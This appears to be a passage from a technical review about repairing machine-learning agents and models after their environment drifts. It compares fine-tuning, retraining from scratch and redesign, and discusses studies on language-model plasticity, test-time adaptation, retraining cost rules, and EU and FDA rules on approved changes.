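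The difference can be large, as in MountainCar. A grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities has 10,000 states, and the task has three actions and up to 200 steps, so the formula for sudden changes, S·A·H, gives 6 million. Ignoring constants, changes in the hardest environment of this size would have to be millions of episodes apart for the agent to avoid losing most of its reward. In comparison, Haj Yahmed and colleagues' agent recovered from its drift in 236 episodes.

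One reason is that the hardest environments have unrelated rules for different states and steps, while a single equation governs all of MountainCar. A change in gravity affects almost every state, so it uses up a large variation budget. But the agent only has to adjust to one new number, and what it learns in one position helps it in others. Predictable drift is even easier to handle. If a pole grows by the same amount every day, an agent that knows this can prepare for the next day's length.

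A real network can also do worse than the theory suggests. The restarting algorithms in these proofs learn equally well after every restart, but a network that is repaired repeatedly can gradually lose its ability to learn. Its repair time h would then grow with each drift, and a system that keeps up at first could fall behind even if the drifts don't become more frequent.

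## Do large pretrained models meet the same limit?

Further training usually works well for large pretrained models when the data change gradually and include the correct answers. In the most direct comparison, language models that were updated regularly nearly matched models retrained from scratch, with less than half the total training. The clearest failures involve image classifiers that learn from their own guesses. Very long training can also make language models harder to adapt, but the measured losses are mostly a few per cent. These studies vary the length of training more than the size of the change, so none locates an adaptation frontier.

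### Updating a language model or retraining it

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Its knowledge ends with its training text, so it gradually goes out of date. Engineers can update it through continued pretraining, which is fine-tuning on newer text of the same broad kind. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) compared continued pretraining with retraining from scratch, using 114 snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024.

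Li and colleagues' main models had 3 billion weights. Each updated model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, with the remaining tokens split equally among the other 113 snapshots. With a total of 440 billion tokens, each update used about 2.9 billion. As a control, they trained seven models from scratch, one for about every two years of data, on 1.16 trillion tokens in total.

The table compares the methods by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Each value is the logarithm of a method's perplexity minus the logarithm of the perplexity of the model retrained in July 2024, so 0.016 means a perplexity about 1.6% higher than that model's.

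| Method | Total tokens | Older snapshots | Current snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain updates | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Updates with a falling learning rate | 440 billion | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Updates with replay | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Updates with replay and a falling learning rate | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Updates with replay and a falling learning rate | 220 billion | 0.025 | 0.055 |
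| Seven models retrained from scratch | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

In a plain update, the learning rate starts at the same maximum each time and decays during the update. The best maximum was a thirtieth of the one used in the initial training. The falling schedule also lowers the maximum from one update to the next. With replay, half of each update's tokens come from the new snapshot and half from all the earlier snapshots in equal shares.

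Plain updates gave the best predictions for the current snapshot, but the model forgot older ones. Combining replay with the falling schedule nearly matched retraining on older snapshots and beat it on current ones, using 62% fewer tokens. The retrained series did worse on current snapshots partly because its newest model could be almost two years old.

The saving comes from reusing one model for many updates. Retraining still did better at the same number of tokens per model. On 22 standard tests of general ability, the model retrained in July 2024 averaged 50.6 after 220 billion tokens, while the best updated model averaged 50.1 after 440 billion. An operator who needs only one model, at the end of the period, would therefore do better to train it from scratch.

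Another run helps explain this gap. Li and colleagues took the model from May 2013, which scored 48.5 on the same tests, and trained it on all the later snapshots at once. It reached 49.9, below the fresh model's 50.6. The old weights may have been a slightly worse starting point, as in Ash and Adams's image classifiers, but this model had also seen far more text from 2013. The 0.7-point difference is also small, given that repeated runs of one method had a standard deviation of 0.3.

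Whether updating fell short also depended on the subject. On the documentation for NumPy, an older programming library, even the best updated model had a log-perplexity 0.024 higher than the retrained series. Updating also did worse on a question-and-answer site about the English language. On the documentation for PyTorch, first released in 2016, plain updates had a log-perplexity 0.059 lower than the retrained series. Replay made the PyTorch results worse because it used part of the training budget on pages written before the library existed.

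For questions about mathematics, a subject that changes slowly, the only method that matched retraining was replay that gave every snapshot an equal share of the budget. But by the hundredth snapshot, this leaves 1% of the budget for new text, and predictions of current web pages got worse. No single mixture of old and new text was best for every subject.

These failures look more like forgetting and limited training than an inability to learn. On average, plain updates gave better predictions on new snapshots than retraining did, which would be unlikely if 113 updates had seriously damaged the network. That average could still hide a decline in the last few years.

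The drift was also mild compared with an eightfold change in pole length. On later snapshots they had not trained on, the models with plain updates had a perplexity only about 16% higher than the July 2024 model did. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can handle a long series of small changes, but it does not test one large change.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

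A model trained for longer can perform better before fine-tuning but worse afterwards. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found this in OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion weights. Its developers had published copies from many stages of training, and the researchers fine-tuned these copies to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

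The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens then scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test, and about 2% lower on science questions, than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. A model with 7 billion weights showed no such loss up to 3 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues propose that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. To test this, they trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage after longer training. With more pretraining, the noisy models improved at first, but they got worse once the added damage outweighed the gains from training.

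They explain the turning point with a simple network that multiplies two d × d matrices and learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the error by σ². It also requires larger weights, which amplify noise. If the noise in each weight has variance γ², the new feature adds 2dγ²σ to the expected error. The total change is

2dγ²σ − σ² = σ·(2dγ² − σ).

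Learning the feature therefore makes the noisy network worse if the feature's strength σ is below 2dγ². For d = 100 and γ = 0.05, this threshold is 0.5, so learning a feature of strength 0.6 helps the network, while learning one of strength 0.4 harms it. Smaller changes to the weights lower the threshold and postpone the damage. Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate keeps the changes smaller, but it can leave the model worse at the new task.

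Springer and colleagues suspect that this sensitivity applies to every kind of change, including direct edits to a few weights, but their experiments cover only fine-tuning and random noise. They also compared later copies of the model with earlier ones and did not include a control trained on the fine-tuning task from fresh weights. The results support the idea that old weights can become a worse starting point, but the natural remedy is an earlier copy or gentler fine-tuning. Training from scratch on the instructions alone would discard everything the model had learned from the web.

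### Tokens or learning rate?

The learning rate fell throughout OLMo-1B's training, so the later copies differ from the earlier ones in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this fall causes much of the harm.

The argument uses sharpness, the curvature of the training error in its steepest direction. In plain gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This is the same stability limit that made confident PPO policies fragile. Reducing the learning rate by a factor of ten lets sharpness rise ten times as high, and an ordinary fine-tuning step can then disturb the model much more.

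SmolLM3-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, is a useful test because its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of the training. Its estimated sharpness stayed level until the learning rate began to fall, then rose steeply. Fine-tuning also started to cause much more forgetting at that point. If the number of training tokens alone were responsible, the change should have been gradual. Rofin and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

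The earlier experiments on small models are partial evidence against this explanation. Springer and colleagues reduced the learning rate to zero in every run, and the models that had trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. But their longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the experiments do not fully separate the effect of those steps from the effect of more tokens.

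In both studies, fine-tuning with a low learning rate caused less forgetting. Rofin and colleagues compared learning rates in four models with a billion weights each. At the same error on the instruction data, a lower rate preserved more of the model's general ability. They found that doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the shift in the model's internal features but less than doubles the reduction in error. Several small steps therefore achieve the same improvement while shifting the features less.

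They recommend the lowest rate that still gives the required performance on the new task. However, their comparison uses training error, so it does not show how well the models follow new instructions. It also has no control model trained from scratch.

### A gradual decline in learning speed

Much of the harm from overtraining is forgetting. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured learning speed instead. They trained eight language models, with 5 to 314 million non-embedding parameters, on eight languages in turn. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of one language before moving to the next, then repeated the cycle with new text.

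After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language not in the cycle, and discarded the copy. They recorded the average error during this training, so a model that learned faster scored better.

At first, learning several languages helped most models learn Vietnamese. Larger models benefited more, and the one with 314 million weights improved by more than 1.5%. Eventually, every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. This slowdown started right after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in the model with 83 million weights.

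Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for the start of the decline:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights outside the token table and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling a model's size lets it train on about 77% more tokens before it declines. The formula predicts that a model with a billion weights will decline after 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion weights after about 9 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this fits the OLMo results, where only the smaller model deteriorated within 3 trillion tokens.

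Some widely used models have trained for longer than that. Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the formula predicts that its decline would start at about 10 trillion. But this prediction extrapolates to a model 25 times as large as any in the experiment. A model also learns the new language best when its decline starts, and only later falls below its first-cycle performance. The model with 27 million weights did so only after training on 320 billion tokens.

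Three of the models also lost learning speed when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language were not necessary for the decline. A falling learning rate cannot explain the decline, because the rate rose briefly at the start of each block and then stayed constant. Stale optimiser state (the training rule's memory of past gradients) cannot explain the decline between languages either, because the researchers reset it each time.

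The usual symptoms of lost plasticity did not consistently explain the decline in learning. More than 95% of the neurons in one layer of the 53-million-weight model became dormant, but in the 12-million-weight model dormancy stopped rising while learning kept getting worse. Average weight size also did not match the decline in every model, and neither did the behaviour of the attention layers, which select relevant earlier tokens.

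The experiment compares each model only with its own state after the first cycle, so it shows that the old weights gradually become a worse starting point, but not whether fresh weights would be better. A fresh model would have to learn Vietnamese from only 5 billion tokens, without help from other languages. Training one from scratch on the same text would show whether an old model ever becomes worse than a new one.

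### Image classifiers that learn from their own guesses

All the language models learned from real text, which contains the correct next token. In test-time adaptation, an image classifier keeps updating after deployment, using unlabeled images that fog or a dirty camera may have changed. Without labels, it can learn only from its own predictions.

Tent, an early method, updates some of a model's weights to make its predictions more confident. Suppose a classifier looks at a foggy picture of a wolf and assigns 60% probability to "dog" and 40% to "wolf". Tent pushes the prediction further towards "dog", which reinforces the mistake. The method works as long as enough of the model's guesses are right.

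*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark to test whether such methods keep working over long runs. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as a common earlier test. Each image has two kinds of damage, such as blur and noise. One slowly increases while the other decreases, and the overall difficulty stays about the same. The study compared adapted classifiers with the original, unchanged classifier and defined collapse as falling below the original's accuracy.

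Press and colleagues also proposed a simple method, RDumb, which restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates. The table shows the percentage of images that a standard 50-layer network classified correctly.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| EATA without its penalty | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
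| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

EATA ignores uncertain predictions and adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. RDumb uses the same training rule without the penalty, so comparing the last two rows shows the effect of the resets. The resets raised accuracy on the medium images from 1.1% to 38.9%. They did little harm because the classifier adapted to a new kind of damage within about 200 updates and deteriorated more slowly than it adapted.

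Of the earlier methods in the study that train a classifier's weights, only EATA avoided collapse at all three levels with this network. It failed with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On the medium images, the transformer's accuracy was 42.0% without adaptation, 38.5% with EATA and 50.2% with RDumb.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation*, attribute these declines to a loss of plasticity. Their method monitors how often an update changes the predicted class, giving more weight to confident changes. This measure usually falls as the classifier settles. When it rises well above its lowest point, the method sets the weights to

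0.2·(current weights) + 0.75·(original weights).

This resembles shrink and perturb, but it adds the original weights instead of random ones. Over RDumb's three difficulty levels and two older tests, the method averaged 40.0% accuracy, compared with 37.9% for RDumb. The mixing contributed little, since in a shorter test, replacing it with a full reset at the same moments lowered accuracy only from 46.6% to 46.1%.

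The timing mattered more, and the best fixed interval depended on the method. In another trial, Tent did best with a reset every 750 updates, while RPL, a method designed to tolerate wrong labels, did best with a reset every 2,500. The automatic trigger performed within 0.3 percentage points of the best fixed interval for both methods, without separate tuning for each.

But Wang and colleagues measure plasticity by accuracy. A classifier that can no longer learn and one that keeps learning from wrong labels both lose accuracy, and a reset helps both. Training a collapsed classifier on correctly labelled images would distinguish between the two causes.

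### How the errors accumulate

Many methods try to reduce wrong labels with two copies of the classifier. The student learns from the labels of the teacher, whose weights slowly follow the student's:

teacher ← β·teacher + (1 − β)·student

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, show how errors can build up in this arrangement:

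1. The teacher mislabels an image, and the student learns the mistake.
2. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.
3. The teacher labels the next images a little less accurately, so the student learns more mistakes.

With the usual β of 0.999, the direct share of the original weights in the teacher falls to 37% after 1,000 updates and to less than 1% after 5,000. Averaging therefore slows the accumulation of errors but does not stop it. If β is 1, the teacher never changes, so its mistakes do not feed back into later labels.

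Sójka and colleagues tested this change on a standard series of damaged images. With one simple training objective, the student's accuracy averaged 27.3% with a moving teacher and 28.8% with a fixed one. The usual test stops after this single run, which showed little of the gap between them. When they repeated the series 20 times, the student averaged 7.9% with the moving teacher and 31.3% with the fixed one, while the unadapted classifier scored 18.0%.

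A fixed teacher also limits how far the student can adapt. In CoTTA, another teacher-student method, fixing the teacher reduced average accuracy over the 20 repetitions from 52.8% to 35.4%. But the moving teacher's advantage may not last. When Sójka and colleagues extended a CoTTA test to 100 repetitions, even a slower-moving teacher ended up with much lower accuracy than the fixed one.

The results of the three studies suggest that the training signal causes the collapse, and the lasting remedy is to add labels or redesign the learning rule. More training would not help, because the collapse happens during training. Starting from fresh weights would not help either, because a random network has no useful guesses to reinforce. A from-scratch control would therefore need labelled images, and none of the three studies includes one.

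Loss of plasticity may still contribute. Sójka and colleagues found that collapse coincided with a sharp fall in the number of independent directions in the network's activity, much like the falling rank in Dohare and colleagues' networks. Some of the remaining errors may also be unavoidable. Even Wang and colleagues' method reached only 12.9% accuracy on the hard images, and a network trained on labelled examples would better show what is achievable.

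### New kinds of input and new tokenisers

Some changes require a redesign before a pretrained model can start to learn. A text model has no input for image pixels, so engineers have to add a component that converts images into signals the model can process, though they can keep the old weights. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B to accept images, the copies with more pretraining did better on the image tasks.

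The copies lost older skills in the process, and those with more pretraining forgot more. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the longest-trained copies ended up worse than some with less pretraining. The experiment had no control that learned text and images together from fresh weights, so it does not show whether retraining would have avoided the loss.

The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, can impose a stricter limit. If it converts all text to lower case and no token contains a capital letter, the model can never write one. Neither further training nor retraining from scratch would fix this unless an engineer also changed the tokeniser. A tokeniser that splits a new language into many small pieces makes the model slower and each text longer in tokens, but the model can still learn the language.

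Changing the tokeniser affects many weights, because the model stores a separate row of weights for each token. The largest model in the Vietnamese experiment had 151,680 possible tokens and, judging from its published proportions, 1,280 weights per token. That makes about 194 million weights, or 38% of the model. Engineers could keep the rest of the network and the rows for tokens that appear in both the old and new lists, but they would need to train the new rows.

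*TiC-LM* used the same tokeniser for all 114 snapshots, in both the updated and the retrained models, so its comparison does not show whether a new tokeniser would have helped with more than a decade of new words. Li and colleagues leave that question to later work.

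## How can an operator choose between fine-tuning, retraining and redesign?

An operator with a simulator can try fine-tuning and retraining on copies of the failed agent and see which works. Without a simulator, the choice depends more on estimates of what each method costs and how often it succeeds. Some operators also need a regulator's approval, which can make an unplanned repair much more expensive.

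### A diagnostic procedure

The simulator must first match the changed environment. In the growing-pole example, the operator would measure the pole and enter its new length. The tests then follow in this order:

1. Check whether the task is feasible, either by finding a working controller or by calculating a physical limit like the one on gravity in MountainCar. If no policy can meet the requirement, the operator has to change the machine or the requirement.
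2. Fine-tune several copies of the agent with different random seeds. Set the training budget in advance, so that a failing repair does not drag on.
3. In parallel, train several agents of the same design from fresh random weights for the same number of steps.
4. If every run fails, repeat both kinds with a larger budget and with more exploration.
5. If both kinds still fail on a feasible task, redesign the agent.

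| Fine-tuned copies | Fresh agents | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed | Succeed | Both starting points are good enough | Deploy whichever agent needed less training |
| Succeed | Fail | The old skills still help | Deploy a fine-tuned agent |
| Fail | Succeed | Something from the old agent holds back learning | Deploy a fresh agent |
| Fail | Fail | The budget, the exploration or the design is inadequate | Change the budget and exploration, then redesign |

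Results from only a few runs can mislead. Suppose all three fresh agents succeed and all three fine-tuned copies fail. If the starting point made no difference, the three successes would still all be fresh agents 1 time in 20. With five runs of each kind, the same split would occur by chance only 1 time in 252.

When every run fails, the learning curves can help the operator decide what to change. If the average return was still rising at the end, training for longer is the natural next test. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because in a task like MountainCar an agent that explores more might suddenly start to improve.

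A redesign can start with the inputs, because the simulator contains values that the agent cannot observe, such as the pole's length. If an agent that receives this value succeeds where the others failed, the real system probably needs a sensor or a memory. If it also fails, the operator can examine the actions, the network and the learning algorithm.

Without a simulator, some of these tests are slow or dangerous. An untrained agent begins with almost random actions, which few operators would allow on a real machine. If the environment keeps drifting, consecutive runs take place under different conditions, so their results are hard to compare.

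With DQN or SAC, the operator can still train a fresh network on experience collected since the change. Nikishin and colleagues used a similar test to separate the effect of an agent's weights from that of its data. The test needs no new exploration, but the operator has to try the resulting policy on the real system to confirm that it works. If the operator can't do that either, a failed repair shows only that the recipe used didn't work within the budget it was given.

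### When to try fine-tuning first

Suppose fine-tuning costs b and succeeds with probability p, and after a failure the operator retrains from scratch at a cost of r. Trying fine-tuning first then costs b + (1 − p)·r on average, while retraining immediately costs r. Fine-tuning first is cheaper if

b < p·r.

In Biagiola and Tonella's standard budget, the fine-tuning budget b is half the retraining budget r. At the 39% success rate that Haj Yahmed and colleagues measured for ordinary fine-tuning, trying it first and retraining if it fails uses an average of 0.5r + 0.61r = 1.11r, which is more than retraining immediately. At Dr. DRL's 55% success rate, the average falls to 0.95r, slightly less than retraining immediately.

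The rule assumes that retraining always works, which neither study tested. Suppose it works with probability q, and the operator tries the other method whenever the first one fails. Fine-tuning first then costs b + (1 − p)·r, and retraining first costs r + (1 − q)·b. Any cost that arises when both methods fail is the same in either order. Fine-tuning first is therefore cheaper if

b/p < r/q.

The better method to start with is the one with the lower cost per success. If fine-tuning costs half as much as retraining and works in 39% of cases, starting with fine-tuning is cheaper when retraining works in fewer than 78% of cases. A retraining success rate below 78% is plausible, since both methods that Haj Yahmed and colleagues tried failed in 41% of their cases.

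The success rates also depend on which drifts the experiment included. Haj Yahmed and colleagues deliberately included environments where they expected fine-tuning to fail. An operator should expect a higher rate than the experiment's if its drifts are mostly mild, and a lower rate if they are severe.

An AlphaTest map gives a better estimate of p because it shows the adaptation probability for a particular change. If b is half of r and retraining always works, the rule favours fine-tuning first when p is above 50%. AlphaTest uses the same threshold to count an environment as adaptable, so under these assumptions the adaptation frontier also separates drifts where the rule favours fine-tuning first from those where it favours immediate retraining.

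Fine-tuning costs less than these figures when it succeeds before using its full budget. If successful runs need only half the budget on average, an attempt with a 39% chance of success costs about 0.40r. The break-even cost is 0.39r, so the two choices cost almost the same.

If fine-tuning fails once, a second attempt is usually less likely to succeed than the first was. Suppose fine-tuning succeeds 90% of the time for half of all drifts and 10% of the time for the other half. The first attempt has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, the drift is probably in the harder half, and a second attempt has only an 18% chance.

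### Adding the cost of downtime

If the system is out of service during repairs and each day of downtime costs d, the operator should add d times each repair's length in days to its cost, b or r. When fine-tuning takes half as long as retraining, b is still half of r, so the choice of which to try first doesn't change. But the cost of downtime can make it worthwhile to run both at once.

For example, suppose fine-tuning takes one day, retraining takes two, and fine-tuning succeeds 39% of the time. If retraining always works, the three strategies compare as follows:

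| Strategy | Average training cost | Average downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain immediately | 1.00r | 2.0 days |
| Fine-tune, then retrain if necessary | 1.11r | 2.2 days |
| Start both and stop retraining if fine-tuning succeeds | 1.31r | 1.6 days |

Here r covers only the cost of training. Fine-tuning and retraining at the same time costs 0.31r more than immediate retraining and saves 0.39 days, so it is worthwhile if a day of downtime costs more than about four fifths of r. It requires enough computers and a simulator or a second machine, since two agents cannot control the same cart.

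### Limiting where an agent may learn

Biagiola and Tonella describe the information in their maps as "key to decide if online, in-the-field learning can be safely enabled". An operator could use a map to decide in advance where to permit online learning. For the DQN agent in CartPole, the frontier lies at a pole length of 2.32 without friction and just above 1.2 at moderate friction. A cautious operator might allow online learning only up to 2.0 and 1.0, to leave room for errors in the map. For longer poles, the system would switch to a fallback and call an engineer.

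This rule works only if someone measures the pole and the friction, because the agent cannot observe either directly. If the original pole might be used again, the operator should also exclude the region where adaptation usually causes regression, or keep a copy of the old weights.

The map covers only repairs that start from the original agent, so the operator should either start every repair from the saved original weights or make a new map each time.

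The learning process can be unsafe even inside the permitted region. AlphaTest counts a run as successful if the agent eventually passes a test, even if it drops the pole hundreds of times first. Those failures are harmless in a simulator, but Biagiola and Tonella note that exploration can be dangerous or expensive in the real world. The live system therefore needs a fallback during the repair, such as a simple hand-written controller, a human operator or a safe stop.

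The operator should test the fallback under drifted conditions too, because the change that broke the agent may also affect a controller designed for the short pole. A good fallback makes downtime less harmful, so the operator can wait for a slower but more reliable repair.

### Forecasting when to retrain

Some changes are gradual, and the operator has to decide when a declining model is bad enough to replace. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, study this decision for classifiers. They express the cost of retraining as

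α = c/(e·N),

where c is the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions per time step. If a model makes 10,000 predictions a week and retraining costs as much as 3,000 errors, α is 0.3. Retraining would then have to reduce the error rate by 3 percentage points for more than ten weeks to pay for itself.

The UPF method uses past models to fit a simple regression that predicts a model's error from when the model was trained, when it will be used and how much the data have shifted. It then estimates the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model. To allow for uncertainty, it compares the 95th percentiles of these two costs and chooses the option with the lower value.

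The comparison included CARA, a method from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) that weighs the loss from an outdated model against the cost of retraining, and ADWIN, a drift detector that ignores that cost. The table shows results for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. Total cost combines the errors with the cost of retraining.

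| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN, sensitive setting | 1.2 | 3.32 | 1.2 | 2.39 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

UPF came very close to the best schedule when the cost of retraining was high. When that cost was low, UPF retrained less than half as often as the best schedule and its total cost was 16% higher. Across the whole range of α, UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. CARA did slightly better at predicting flight delays, contrary to the abstract's claim that UPF consistently outperformed the other methods on all seven. UPF's largest lead was in identifying wild animals in photographs, where its cost was about 18% below the next best method's, though that result comes from only three trials.

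Regol and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of retrainings, which an operator can check before forecasting anything. Over T time steps, the optimal schedule contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is the largest difference in error rate between two successive models on the same data. For T = 10 and L = 0.01, the optimal schedule contains no retraining when α is above 0.81.

A direct calculation gives a stricter limit. A model trained at step t can beat the original by at most t·L at each of the remaining 11 − t steps. Since t·(11 − t) is at most 30, one retraining saves at most 0.30. The operator can therefore rule it out whenever α exceeds 0.30.

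UPF helps with gradual change, but it needs a history of earlier models and labelled data. The main experiments began with a history of about seven time steps. A first, sudden drift would leave UPF with little relevant history to use. UPF also treats retraining as a single option, whether the new model starts from old or fresh weights. An operator choosing between these would need separate forecasts of their costs and results.

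### Lifelong self-adaptation

Gheibi and Weyns (2022) automate more of the repair in *Lifelong Self-Adaptation*. They study software that adjusts another system's settings and uses a learned model to predict the effects. They add a second loop that monitors this model by comparing new data with stored situations. If the data match none of them, the loop records a new situation and trains the model on data from that situation.

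One experiment simulated a network of 15 wireless sensors. Every few minutes, the software used a model's predictions to choose among 216 combinations of signal strength and message routes, aiming to limit lost messages and energy use. Periods of extra radio interference, such as construction machinery might cause, made those predictions less accurate. The network lost a median of 19.6% of messages with a model that learned continuously but had no second loop, and about 11.5% with the loop. With perfect predictions, it would have lost 8.8%.

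Retraining the model on all past data in every cycle worked about as well, but took longer as the data accumulated. Gheibi and Weyns estimate that after 6,500 cycles, or about six weeks at the experiment's pace, one update would take longer than the 9.5 minutes available. Their method uses at most the last 1,000 entries for a situation. Retraining from scratch on the same 1,000 entries might also be fast enough, so the comparison does not show that an operator should keep the old weights.

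A second experiment used three years of data from 16 gas sensors that slowly deteriorated. A classifier that was never updated identified the gas correctly 35% of the time. Regular updates raised this to 77%, and the second loop raised it to 88%. But the second loop relied on an operator to check the five most uncertain readings in each new situation, so some of its advantage may come from the additional labels.

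In a later study, *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems*, Gheibi and Weyns (2022) consider cases in which drift leaves the system with no setting that meets its original goals. The software groups the new possible outcomes, and an operator ranks them. The ranking changes the task specification, so this approach goes further than retraining.

In the main sensor-network test, average utility during the drift was 0.80 with the operator's ranking and 0.58 without it, compared with 0.81 for an ideal classifier. Higher utility means the network better satisfies its users' preferences. However, the simulator supplied the rankings automatically and always followed the users' stated preferences. A real operator could respond late or rank the outcomes badly.

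Both studies exclude software redesign. Their loops can update a model or request new priorities, but an engineer would still have to add a sensor or change the available actions.

### Planned and unplanned changes in regulation

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to pass a conformity assessment. *Article 43* (European Commission) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Under paragraph 4, a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

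The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require another assessment, so a redesign would often need one. Fine-tuning within documented limits fits the exception well. Retraining from scratch is less certain to fit, because the recital describes systems that adapt automatically and engineers usually start a full retraining themselves.

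*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, lists routine retraining among its unclear cases. In its example, a company regularly retrains a recruitment system on the last twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the system's performance may shift between demographic groups.

The rules are also changing. In June 2026, CERRE wrote that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. EU lawmakers had agreed on an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the duties for high-risk systems to late 2027 or 2028. In September, the Commission's copy of Article 43 carried a notice that this law had amended the article but the page still showed the old text. Providers should check the amended version before they rely on the exception.

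In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the agency's current final guidance. A plan has three parts: the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

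FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous edition, divides the method into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It also states that the guidance is not legally binding and that manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the August guidance also sets out when a change still requires a new application.

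Both systems distinguish changes by whether the regulator or assessor could examine them in advance, not simply by whether training starts from old or new weights. An adaptation map could help a manufacturer justify the limits in such a plan, although neither regulator mentions this method.

Advance approval can also change which order of repair is cheapest. If a plan covers fine-tuning but retraining would need a new assessment costing g, the cost rule for trying fine-tuning first becomes b < p·(r + g). If b is half of r and fine-tuning succeeds 39% of the time, fine-tuning first is cheaper once g exceeds 28% of r.

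A planned change to one system can still cause problems in others. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds from the first one's estimates. An approved update could make these estimates more accurate for elderly patients, yet leave the alarms badly calibrated. An operator should therefore also test any systems that depend on the repaired one.
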